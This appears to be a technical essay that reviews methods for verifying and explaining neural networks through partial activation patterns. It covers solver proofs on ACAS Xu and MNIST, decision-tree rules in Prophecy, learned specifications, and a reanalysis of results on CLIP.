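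The disagreement also depends on what counts as a fault. Most of the experiments above count adversarial examples, which are easy to detect automatically because a slightly altered image should keep its label. A metric that is little help in finding these could still help to find ordinary mistakes on unusual but natural images, or the reverse.

Under these metrics, a neuron counts as covered once a single test turns it on, even if the network misclassifies other inputs with the same activation pattern. DeepConcolic could use linear programming to check whether the network gives the same label to every input in each new test's activation region. Other researchers instead measure coverage by rules learned from many runs.

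## Solver proofs for patterns that constrain only some neurons

The activation region around one real image rarely contains another. A partial pattern can cover many more inputs, and the guarantee still holds if a solver proves that none of them violates the output property.

The difficulty of this proof depends on which neurons are free. For each neuron that the pattern fixes, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives the solver Marabou linear constraints like those in DeepConcolic. Each free neuron leaves two cases to consider, so k free neurons allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Freeing a neuron may add inputs to the set, but it tends to make the proof harder.

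### Freeing neurons from the output backwards

The method that Gopinath and colleagues proposed in 2019, *iterative relaxation*, starts from one input that has the required output.

1. Record the full activation pattern and ask the solver whether every input with this pattern has the output property. If not, stop and return the activation region together with its decision condition.
2. Otherwise free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. If the property still follows, leave them free and move back one layer.
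3. When freeing a layer breaks the guarantee, restore that layer's requirements. This is the *critical layer*.
4. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time. Leave each one free if the property still follows, and restore it otherwise.

Working backwards from the output keeps the pattern closed, because no constrained neuron depends on a free one. The inputs that satisfy the final pattern therefore still form a convex region, though they no longer share one formula for the scores.

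In the small network with neurons A to D, take the input (1, 0) and the property "class 1 has the higher score":

| Requirements | Does the property follow? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B on, C on, D off | yes | try freeing the second layer |
| A on, B on | no, (4, 3) belongs to class 2 | restore C and D |
| A on, B on, D off | no, (2, 1) is a tie | keep C |
| A on, B on, C on | yes | free D |

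The final rule is "A on, B on, C on". It is shorter than the full pattern but covers the same inputs, because D is always off when C is on. Relaxing a pattern adds inputs only if the freed neurons can switch while the remaining constraints hold.

In a larger network they often can. Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons and listed 22 patterns, including these:

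| Digit | Neurons still constrained | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | all of layer 1 and one in layer 2 | 3,904 |
| 0 | all of layer 1 and eight in layer 2 | 2,010 |
| 1 | all of layers 1 to 3 and one in layer 4 | 12 |
| 5 | all of layers 1 to 5 and two in layer 6 | 1 |
| 9 | all ten layers | 1 |

MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so the first pattern covers a large share of the sixes. But half of the 22 patterns had a support below 20, and the three patterns for the digit 9 had supports of 236, 10 and 1. The result evidently depends heavily on the starting image. If the critical layer comes late, all the layers before it stay fixed, and the pattern covers little more than the original activation region.

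When a proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample, an image that satisfies the pattern but gets a different label. Gopinath and colleagues treat such images as potential adversarial examples.

### Minimal patterns and the weakest pattern

Iterative relaxation returns a *minimal* pattern, meaning that no smaller closed part of it would still guarantee the property. One pass through the critical layer is enough. Freeing more neurons can only add inputs, so if freeing a neuron lets in a counterexample now, it would also do so later. The earlier layers must stay fixed as long as any neuron of the critical layer does, since in a fully connected network all their neurons feed into it.

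The *weakest* pattern is the one that constrains the fewest neurons, and a minimal pattern can constrain more. Suppose constraining neuron P alone guarantees the class, and so does constraining Q and R together. If the algorithm tries to free P first, it succeeds because Q and R suffice, and it ends with two constraints instead of one. Guaranteeing the weakest pattern would require enumerating the closed patterns, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Iterative relaxation needs at most n + m solver calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the largest number of neurons in a layer. For an ACAS Xu network, counting the input and output layers, that is 8 + 50 = 58 calls.

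The bound limits the number of solver calls but not how long each one takes, so any call may time out. An analyst can then restore the neurons that call was testing, which keeps the guarantee, but the pattern may no longer be minimal.

Gopinath and colleagues note that the neurons in the critical layer can come in any order. The resulting pattern is minimal whatever the order, but the order can change which inputs it covers. We can see this by starting again from (1, 0) with the weaker property "class 1 scores at least as high as class 2". If C comes first, the result is "A on, B on, D off", which covers 21.9% of the directions in the plane and includes a region of ties. If D comes first, the result is "A on, B on, C on", which covers 18.9%. Both patterns are minimal and constrain three neurons, so the number of constrained neurons doesn't determine how many inputs a pattern covers.

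### Proving a property in two halves

A partial pattern can also help to prove a statement that someone has written in advance, such as a safety property of ACAS Xu. Such a statement has the form "every input in this set has this output". Gopinath and colleagues look for a layer pattern σ that links the two:

- input condition ⇒ σ
- σ ⇒ output property

Together they give input condition ⇒ output property. In software verification, an intermediate statement of this kind is an *interpolant*.

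In the small network, let the input condition be 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0, and let σ be "C on, D off". The ranges computed earlier by abstract interpretation show that C is always on and D always off in this box, which proves the first half. For the second half, D outputs zero under σ, so class 1 scores C and class 2 scores −C, and class 1 has the higher score because C is positive.

The first half involves only the network up to the layer of σ. The second half often needs nothing before that layer, and here it used neither the inputs nor neurons A and B. An analyst can reuse the second half for every other input condition with the same output property. If the first half fails, the original statement may still be true, because σ is only one way of guaranteeing the output.

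### The ACAS Xu proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tested this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. They used Reluplex, an earlier solver for ReLU networks. They took candidate patterns from decision trees trained on recorded runs to predict the advisory from neuron statuses.

About 28% of the inputs (109,417) satisfied the most useful pattern, which was for "clear of conflict" at layer 5. Reluplex could not prove the original rule. In such cases, the method strengthens the pattern in stages. It first adds every neuron in the layer that has the same status on all the recorded inputs satisfying the pattern. If that fails, it constrains every neuron in the layer to the status it has on one of those inputs. After two refinement steps, the proof succeeded within five minutes.

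The support of 109,417 is for the pattern before refinement. Adding neurons that never varied in the data keeps all the recorded inputs but can exclude unrecorded ones. Matching a single input can exclude much more. The paper doesn't report the strengthened pattern's support, so the proof may cover less than 28% of the data.

The researchers also split the layer pattern into 3,600 closed patterns that fix every neuron up to layer 5, corresponding to 5,532 recorded inputs. Reluplex proved all 3,600 in about a minute each. Each region contains only about 1.5 recorded inputs on average, so a layer pattern can cover much more than any one of its convex regions.

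When a network has only five inputs, people can read such regions directly. Linear programming finds a wide box inside a region by requiring each inequality to hold at the corner where it is hardest to satisfy. For example, the region x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 contains the box 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ −2. The first inequality is hardest to satisfy at (1, −2) and the second at (2, −2), and each holds at that corner.

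For ACAS Xu, the boxes gave ranges of distance, angle and speed that should lead to a particular advisory. In another case, the solver showed that neither aircraft's speed mattered to a "clear of conflict" pattern at one distance and pair of angles. Domain experts confirmed that several of these properties were valid and new to them. Their confirmation is a valuable independent check, but some boxes came from patterns that Reluplex had failed to prove within 12 hours.

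The team then tried three safety properties, each requiring "clear of conflict" throughout a given set of encounters:

| Property | Direct proof | Proof with the help of the layer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour for the first set of jobs, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes for the first set of jobs, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

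Property 1 is the clearest success. All 195 relevant training inputs satisfied the layer-5 pattern, and Reluplex proved one half in five minutes and the other in two. Learning patterns for every layer took another four and a half minutes, but the total time saved is still large. However, the proof succeeded only with 48 of the layer's 50 neurons constrained. The set of encounters must therefore be narrow enough that nearly every neuron in the layer keeps the same status throughout, and many properties won't meet that condition.

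For the other two properties, no layer pattern covered all the relevant inputs. The best one covered 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs for property 2 and 256 of 441 for property 3. The researchers therefore took the activation patterns of the covered inputs up to layer 5 and ran a separate proof for each. They then split the part of the input set outside these patterns' boxes into pieces and checked the pieces in parallel. The layer pattern helped choose the cases, but the solver had to prove the output property directly in each one.

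These times can't be compared with those of the direct proofs, because the table gives the time for the longest job in the second stage, while the total computation depends on the number of jobs, which the paper doesn't report. The paper also doesn't compare this way of dividing the encounters with others, which might have worked too. Still, the method settled a property that the direct attempt could not, and anyone with enough processors would care more about waiting time than total computation.

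### Prophecy's proving loop

In 2019, users had to pass each learned rule to the solver themselves. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which calls Marabou automatically. In this version, rules can contain thresholds, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02", as well as on/off requirements.

For a given class, Prophecy picks the rule with the highest support and computes two boxes from the training inputs that satisfy it. The input box spans the lowest to highest observed value of each input variable, and the layer box does the same for each neuron in the rule's layer. For each rival class, Marabou then searches for an input inside both boxes on which the rival scores higher. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the boxes and tries again with the remaining rivals.

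| Attempt | Inputs searched | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all inputs inside both boxes | none of these inputs gives the rival a higher score |
| 2 | inputs in the input box that produce exactly the layer values of one training input | the same, but only for these inputs |
| 3 | that one training input | the network's answer on that input |

Only the first attempt can prove much about new inputs, and it does not cover every input that satisfies the rule. The paper describes this attempt as covering the rule's entire region, but the boxes span only the range of values in the observed inputs. An unseen image can satisfy the rule and still have a pixel or neuron value outside that range, so the proof would not apply to it.

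The second attempt establishes very little and doesn't need a solver, because the later layers of an ordinary feed-forward network receive exactly the same numbers as they do for the training input and so must return the same scores. The third attempt only repeats a single run. Shrinking the boxes guarantees that the procedure ends with a proof, but that proof may cover no more than the original test did.

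A counterexample in the first attempt shows that the rule is false for at least one input, while a timeout doesn't show whether the rule is true or false. Prophecy may exclude one rival digit throughout both boxes and another only for a single image, so users should check which attempt succeeded for each rival.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the loop on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 32 and ten neurons. A rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332, passed on the first attempt in 15 seconds. The proof establishes that no other digit scores higher than 5 on any input inside the two boxes. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the proof.)

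This result is less impressive than it looks. The rule concerns the last dense layer, which has ten neurons and so apparently holds the ten digit scores. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the others to stay below 1,800, which already puts neuron 5 above those eight. Only the comparison with neuron 9, whose limit is 2,664, remains to be proved. Gopinath and colleagues had themselves warned in 2019 that properties of layers too close to the output can be uninteresting.

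A rule for the digit 2 in the 32-neuron layer, with a support of 917, was a better test. Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 on the first attempt but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. The rule is therefore only partly proved, and it remains unknown whether the network can classify an input inside the boxes as 0, 1 or 3.

The tool also accepts networks that predict a number instead of a class. For a network that predicts the noise of an airfoil, the solver can't check that every prediction is within 0.192 of the correct value, because nobody knows the correct value for every possible input. The paper instead uses a range as the output property, from 0.192 below the lowest prediction on the supporting training inputs to 0.192 above the highest. Even if a proof showed that predictions stay in this range, they could still be wrong.

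### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues used partial patterns more ambitiously, as *specifications*, which are precise statements of what a system should do. Most verification of image classifiers uses specifications based on *norm balls*. A norm ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from a reference image by more than a set amount ε. The specification requires the classifier to give every image in the ball the same label as the reference image.

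They object that norm balls almost never contain new images. In their example, a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set differs from its closest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassifies an altered version of that training image at a distance of only 0.2, so no provable ball around the training image can reach the test image. The largest radius ε for MNIST in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, was 0.05, and no two MNIST images of the same digit were that close together.

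Geng and colleagues instead mine one pattern per class from the training data:

1. Run the network on all training images with the label.
2. For each neuron, calculate the share of these images that turn it on.
3. Require the neuron to be on if the share is at least δ, and off if it is at most 1 − δ. Leave it free otherwise.

A lower δ makes the pattern stricter. In their small illustration, ten points of one class differ only in the second of six neurons, which is off for eight points and on for two. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves this neuron unconstrained, so all ten points satisfy it. With δ = 0.8, the pattern requires the neuron to be off, which excludes the two points where it is on.

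The method treats each neuron separately, so δ is not the share of images that satisfy the whole pattern. At δ = 0.99, each requirement may exclude up to 1% of the training images, and these losses add up across neurons. Adding up the paper's figures for the 10,000 MNIST test images gives:

| δ | Images that satisfy the pattern of their own digit | Cases of an image satisfying another digit's pattern |
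|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The patterns at δ = 0.99 cover 78% of the test images, while norm balls around the training images cover none. Coverage does not guarantee correct labels, so Marabou must still verify that every input satisfying a pattern gets the right label.

At δ = 0.99, the solver proved that no image anywhere in the input space satisfies the pattern for the digit 1 and gets a different label. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 MNIST test images of a 1, so the paper's headline figure of 84% applies only to that digit. The paper reports no such proof over the entire input space for the other nine digits.

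The looser pattern at δ = 1 covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but Marabou could prove far less with it. Even within 0.2 of the training image mentioned above, Marabou could exclude only two of the nine other digits. It found counterexamples for four and timed out on three. Without any pattern, it excluded none.

A second series of proofs combined patterns with norm balls, so the solver only had to consider images that met both conditions. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples. With the δ = 0.99 patterns, Marabou proved all seven robust at ε = 0.05 and six of them robust even at ε = 0.3. The network still misclassifies the known adversarial examples, but they don't satisfy the patterns. "Robust" here means that an image keeps its label under changes within ε that also preserve the required neuron statuses, and an attacker has no reason to preserve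 them.

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. No neuron had the same status for every image of a class, so no pattern existed at δ = 1. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.9, Marabou proved three of seven images robust, each against only one other class. The paper doesn't report how many test images satisfy these patterns. On MNIST, only 8% of test images satisfied the patterns at the same δ, so the CIFAR-10 patterns may cover very few.

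Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input could satisfy the patterns for two different digits at once. At δ = 1 they found such an input for every pair, but at δ = 0.99 they proved that no pair has one. Some pairs can be ruled out without a solver, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

### Removing neurons that the proof doesn't need

The mined patterns include every neuron that behaves consistently within a class, whether or not it matters to the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore look for minimal patterns. Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, removes the constraint on one neuron at a time and leaves it out if Marabou can still complete the proof. This resembles the last step of iterative relaxation, but the pattern needn't be closed. Coarsen can free a neuron in the first layer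 while still constraining one in the third, so it has more ways to widen a pattern, but the resulting region may not be convex.

One solver call per neuron takes too long in large networks. A second version uses random sampling to reduce the number of calls. A third uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons are essential, and calls the solver only at the end. The estimate is unproven until that final check, which can fail if the estimate is wrong.

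Geng and colleagues illustrate the effect on a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu inputs, a head-on encounter in which "weak left" is the advisory for an irregularly shaped area. They compare how much of this area different specifications can cover:

| Specification | Share of the "weak left" area |
|---|---|
| Norm balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns from the three points and their surroundings | 7.64% |
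| One common pattern from the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after coarsening | 32.43% |

Combining examples helps more than removing neurons in this case. Even the best pattern leaves two thirds of the area without a guarantee, although the researchers had used data from all of it. In other experiments, they estimated that minimal patterns enlarge the provable region by several orders of magnitude. Useful coverage may grow much less, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions most of the added volume can consist of images that nobody would ever take.

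### A specification taken from the network it judges

An activation pattern used as a specification comes from the network it is meant to check. If the network has learned a mistake, the pattern may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that satisfies their verified pattern for 1. (Their coverage table lists no such image for that pattern, so the example may come from a different version of it.) They attribute the mismatch with the label to the data and consider the image ambiguous even to people. They may well be right about this image, but the proof can't confirm it.

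Their main defence is that there is no better alternative. People use machine learning for tasks such as digit recognition because nobody can write down a definition of a 1, yet verification requires such a definition. The 2024 paper calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and concludes that specifications have to be learned as well. On this view, a norm ball is also a learned specification, but a badly overfitted one, because it assumes the correct label only within a tiny neighbourhood of each example. Geng and colleagues build on the trained network because its internal features group images of a digit far better than pixel-level distances do.

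This is a good argument for learning specifications, but it doesn't make the learned ones independent. The mined patterns have some outside support, because the algorithm groups training images by their human labels, and a pattern that fits most images labelled 1 and no others is unlikely to be arbitrary. But that support doesn't extend beyond the data, and the solver also covers images that resemble no digit at all. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a counterexample may be "garbage", in which case it suggests refining the pattern instead of blaming the network. Someone then has to decide which counterexamples are garbage, and that judgement comes from outside the network.

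It seems better to take specifications from an independent source where one exists. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from reference algorithms for networks that control parts of computer systems. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and experts can check them against what they know about the task. An activation pattern refers to particular neurons, so it loses its meaning when someone trains a new network. The boxes for ACAS Xu are a compromise, because they translate patterns into distances, angles and speeds that experts can judge. No similarly readable translation is available for an image with 784 pixels.

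### How large a network solvers can handle

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. The experiments with patterns give some idea of what has been practical:

| Solver and year | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2019 | ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | safety properties took from 31 minutes to over 12 hours without a pattern |
| Marabou, 2023 | MNIST, four or six layers of 256 neurons | one digit's pattern proved over the whole input space |
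| Marabou, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 2,568 ReLUs | some proofs within norm balls, against one rival class |
| Marabou, 2025 | MNIST, small convolutional network | one rule proved in 15 seconds, another undecided for three of nine rivals |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of difficulty. The ACAS Xu network is the smallest in the table but was the hardest for the solver, because its properties covered a large set of inputs without fixing any neuron's activation status. In the MNIST proofs, the pattern already fixed the status of many neurons.

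Solver proofs are still impractical for well-known image classifiers. Geng and colleagues estimated minimal patterns for VGG-19, a large convolutional network from 2014, but called verifying them impractical. They supported the patterns with heat maps showing that the essential neurons respond to recognisable parts of the image. The heat maps make the patterns plausible as explanations but give no guarantee about other images.

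These experiments all used Reluplex or Marabou, so they don't show how the fastest verifiers would perform on the same patterns. Many verifiers replace each ReLU with linear bounds, which can be orders of magnitude faster than Marabou's exact search but may give an inconclusive answer. Tools such as α,β-CROWN therefore add branch and bound, which splits the problem by whether a ReLU is active or inactive. A partial pattern should suit this approach well, because it settles some of the splits in advance.

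Verifiers could also reuse facts about partial patterns. POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, a project page last updated in October 2025, proposes storing facts such as "if neuron A is on and neuron B is off, neuron C cannot be on". A verifier obtains such a fact whenever it rules out a combination of statuses, and could use it to skip similar combinations when checking a slightly changed network. The researchers were still working on making the stored facts general enough to be useful, and the page reports no measurements of the time saved.

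## Rules learned from many recorded runs and checked on held-out data

A solver may need hours for a single rule, and on a large network it may never finish. In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues therefore proposed a second method for finding partial patterns, which can work without a solver. The method records many runs, searches the records for patterns that always occurred with the required output, and checks these patterns on other data. The resulting rules can cover thousands of real images, but the evidence for them is statistical.

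### Growing a decision tree from recorded runs

Prophecy takes its rules from a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a predicted label.

1. Run the network on every input in a training set and store the on/off status, or the value, of each neuron in one layer.
2. Label each run by whether the output property held.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the stored statuses or values.
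4. Keep each path that ends in a *pure* leaf, where all the training inputs have the same label. The tests along the path form a rule.
5. Sort the rules by support and check them on held-out data. A user can also pass them to a solver.

The 2019 paper illustrates this using five inputs to the small network with neurons A to D. The output property is "class 1 has the higher score", and the tree uses only the first hidden layer.

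| Input | A | B | Class 1 higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The paper's tree gives the rule "A on, B off" for class 1, with a support of two. The analysis of the six regions showed that this rule is true. The path "A on, B on" ends in a mixed leaf because (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same statuses but different classes, so Prophecy discards that path.

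The tree must have tested A first. If it had tested B first, it would have stopped on the "off" side, where both inputs belong to class 1, and produced the shorter rule "B off". That rule also fits all five rows, but it is false because the input (−2, 1) turns B off and produces a tie. If inputs are spread evenly over a disc around the origin, half of those that turn B off produce a tie. Standard tree-growing methods would test B first, because they pick the test that leaves the labels least mixed. On the common Gini measure, testing B leaves an impurity of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for A.

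Prophecy keeps only rules with 100% precision on the training data. That precision doesn't guarantee that a rule from a pure leaf holds for other inputs.

When the property concerns the predicted class, a single tree can predict the class directly and provide rules for every class. On the ACAS Xu network, this took about 45 seconds per layer and produced about 45,000 patterns across five layers and five advisories. Many patterns had few supporting inputs. For example, the 776 patterns for "weak left" at layer 5 averaged fewer than five each.

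The best learned patterns have much larger support than the best ones from iterative relaxation. In the MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, a learned pattern for the digit 0 constrains only six neurons in layer 7 and has a support of 5,333, compared with 2,010 for the best pattern from iterative relaxation.

The 2025 version of Prophecy lets users label runs by predicted class, by whether the prediction was correct, by both, or with their own labels. A solver can't prove the rules about correctness, because it doesn't have the correct class for each input.

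### Thresholds admit more rules

The neurons' values can separate (1, 0) from (4, 3), which their on/off statuses cannot do. A outputs 1 for both inputs, while B outputs 1 for the first and 7 for the second. If the tree that starts with A is allowed to use values, it can learn the rule "A above 0.5, B at most 4", which covers all three class 1 inputs in the table and so has a recall of 100% there instead of 67%.

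A neuron is "on" when its value is above zero, so every on/off rule is also a threshold rule. A decision tree that uses on/off states has only one possible test per neuron, while a tree that uses values can split at any gap between neighbouring values in the data, which can mean tens of thousands of possible tests per neuron on MNIST. A tree that uses values can also test the same neuron twice and so confine it to a range.

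When more tests are available, a tree is more likely to use one that fits the training data by accident. The new rule for the small network is false because the input (2, 1) satisfies it, with A at 1 and B at 3, but produces a tie.

### What a clean test can show

When a proof is not feasible, Gopinath and colleagues suggested aiming for a probabilistic guarantee that the output property holds with at least a chosen probability when an input satisfies the pattern. The actual probability is the rule's true precision, which held-out data can only estimate.

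Suppose n independent test inputs satisfy a rule and none of them violates it. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a rule makes no errors on 300 held-out inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. Only inputs that satisfy the rule's condition count toward the 300, so even a large test set gives little support to a rule with low recall.

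The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test data. It does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker searching for violations, or images from a camera in worse light. The test cases must also be independent, so ten frames from one second of video do not count as ten cases.

It matters, too, how many rules the analyst has tried. A rule with a violation rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 cases. Out of 1,000 such rules, about 370 would look perfect. A simple correction for m rules divides the 5% by m, and the bound becomes

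(3 + ln m)/n

For the 45,000 ACAS Xu patterns, this bound is about 13.7/n, more than four times the bound for a single rule. A rule doesn't need the correction if the analyst picked it by its training support before looking at the test data.

### Three rules for MNIST

The 2025 paper by Gopinath and colleagues gives test results for three rules from the small convolutional network described earlier. Two of the rules are each for images that the network correctly classifies as a particular digit, and the third is for images it misclassifies.

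| Conclusion | Conditions | Training support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct 2 | 15 on/off statuses in the 32-neuron layer | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| correct 5 | 12 thresholds in the last layer | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| misclassified | 7 thresholds in the 32-neuron layer | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

If the test set was the usual one of 10,000 images, about 700 of them met the condition of the rule for 5. None violated the rule, so the upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.4% for digits from the same source. The rule for 2 applied to about 200 images, and roughly ten violated it. It therefore does not guarantee correct classification, although it had no exceptions among 917 training images.

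The table doesn't show that thresholds are better than on/off statuses, because the rules for 2 and 5 concern different digits and layers, and a precise rule is easy to find among the last layer's digit scores.

Performance dropped the most from training to test data for the rule for misclassified images. Its support and recall imply that the network misclassified only about 107 of the training images, so the tree had few examples to learn from. Some monitoring tools rely on such rules, so the rules' weak performance on new data is a practical concern.

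### Skipping the later layers

A rule at an early layer can also save computation. If an input satisfies a rule for class 3, the program can return 3 at once and skip the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and an accuracy of 0.9943. They learned on/off rules at the first max pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and used only the rules whose precision on 5,000 validation images exceeded a threshold.

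With the threshold at 0.98, inference took 22% less time on a separate test set, and accuracy fell to 0.9903. The authors considered this promising, but the lower accuracy means 97 errors on 10,000 images instead of 57, an increase of 70%.

Rules at the second max pooling layer reduced accuracy less but also saved less time, because fewer layers remained to skip. If the rules were formally proved, the shortcut would not reduce accuracy.

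A precision threshold alone is a weak filter. If only ten validation images meet a rule's condition and all ten match its prediction, the rule passes at any threshold, yet its true violation rate could be as high as 26%. Requiring at least 150 such images with no violations would lower that bound to 2%.

### A test on CLIP

Most of the networks so far have been tiny by current standards. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting caption. They looked for rules that distinguish CLIP's correct answers from its mistakes on 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks, 98.12% of which it classified correctly.

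For this they took 400 correctly classified and 97 misclassified images. Each image gave 263,168 activations from one layer of the image encoder, made up of 1,024 values at each of 257 positions. Extracting the activations took 262 seconds and learning the rules took 81 seconds, so the tool can process a model of this size. The rules themselves were disappointing:

| Conclusion | Conditions | Training support | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
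|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | 6 | 277 | 100% | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 21 | 100% | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

A precision of 66.99% means little without knowing how many of the test images CLIP classified correctly. The paper doesn't give this number, but the published figures allow a reconstruction:

- 277 / 0.9233 = 300 correct images in the training set, which leaves 400 − 300 = 100 for testing.
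- 21 / 0.4375 = 48 incorrect images in the training set, which leaves 97 − 48 = 49 for testing.
- A recall of 69.00% means that 69 of the 100 correct test images satisfied the "correct" rule.
- A precision of 66.99% then means that 103 images satisfied it in total, since 69 / 103 = 0.6699.

| Test images (reconstructed) | Satisfied the "correct" rule | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP correct | 69 | 31 | 100 |
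| CLIP wrong | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| All | 103 | 46 | 149 |

CLIP was correct on 100 of the 149 test images, or 67.1%, so the rule's precision is no better than picking images at random. The rule covered 69.0% of the images CLIP got right and 69.4% of those it got wrong, so it did not distinguish between them on new images. The rule for mistakes did hardly better. Four of the 11 images that satisfied it were mistakes, while picking 11 images at random would give between three and four on average.

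Gopinath and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM [vision-language model] behavior". For the "correct" rule, their table reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 96.01 on the training images and 67.98 on the test images, with an average of 82.00. The training score, which raises this average, is weak evidence because the tool keeps only pure leaves.

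The result is unsurprising because the tree could choose among 263,168 values to separate 348 training images, so some thresholds will fit well by accident. Each value also belongs to one position in the image, so a rule may stop working when the same car appears slightly further left.

In an appendix, the team tried to improve the rules by splitting the images into four cases. The figures in the table again fit a test set of 149 images, so the counts and base rates below are reconstructed in the same way:

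| Case | Base rate in the test set | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, CLIP wrong | 21 of 149 (14%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4.76% |
| car, CLIP correct | 50 of 149 (34%) | 26 of 44 (59%) | 52% |
| truck, CLIP correct | 50 of 149 (34%) | 27 of 46 (59%) | 54% |
| truck, CLIP wrong | 28 of 149 (19%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 10.71% |

These rules beat the base rates, but they may only separate cars from trucks, which is much easier than spotting CLIP's mistakes. A rule satisfied by every car and no trucks, whether or not CLIP was correct, would have a precision of 50 out of 71, or 70%, for "car, CLIP correct". The same kind of rule for trucks would reach 64%. Both are above the 59% that the learned rules achieved. Only the two rules for mistakes could show progress on the harder task, and just 12 test images satisfied either of them.

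The experiment is small and covers one layer of one model, so better rules may exist elsewhere in CLIP. The 97 mistakes in this sample seem to be all that CLIP made on the 5,173 photographs, so a fairer attempt would need a harder dataset that gives many more mistakes to learn from.

### Features that people can name

The labels in a decision tree can describe the input instead of the network's output. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues used features that people can name, such as whether a photograph of a runway contains a shadow. People label the images by hand, and the decision tree is trained to find neuron values that go with each label. The resulting rules can help engineers find similar images, describe the situations in which a model fails, or connect a network to written requirements.

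Such a rule supports a weaker claim about the network than a rule about its output does. It shows that the neurons carry information about shadows, but not that shadows influence the answer. To show influence, one would have to change the neuron values and check whether the answer changes. Nobody has a formula for a shadow either, so the rule can be tested only on held-out data.

The authors described their evidence from two case studies as initial. One network, TaxiNet, tracks the centre line of a runway, and the other, YOLOv4-Tiny, detects objects for autonomous driving. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study with the same main title, could not repeat these experiments exactly. Boeing owns the TaxiNet data, the code was not public, and the YOLO network had been retrained with unpublished settings. They therefore wrote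 their own version and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The averages for the best rule per feature are:

| Study | Network or data | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | TaxiNet | 76.65% | 61.88% | 3.5 |
| Original | YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.25% | 32.13% | 18.1 |
| Replication | MNIST | 99.63% | 60.30% | 23.4 |
| Replication | Lymphoma | 99.37% | 46.08% | 14.0 |

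Every rule in the table had a training precision of 100%. On test images, the TaxiNet rule for "no skid marks" had a precision of 0%, and the rule for "aircraft on the centre line" had a precision of 13.5%. The replicators point out that only five training images satisfied the skid rule. Even if a rule had no violations on five independent test images, its violation rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

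Formica and colleagues take the higher precision in their study as confirmation that the method is mature. The larger datasets probably did help, since the original study had only 450 images for TaxiNet and 4,000 for YOLOv4-Tiny. But Formica and colleagues also used easier features. On MNIST these were the ten digits and groups of digits, such as "line" for 1, 4 and 7, and on the lymphoma images they were the three types and pairs of types. A network trained to tell these classes apart is bound to hold the information, whereas TaxiNet was not trained to recognise shadows.

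The lymphoma figures need further caution. The 442,398 image patches came from only 374 microscope images, and patches from the same image resemble each other, so there are far fewer independent cases than patches. The team also kept only patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%, which removed the difficult ones.

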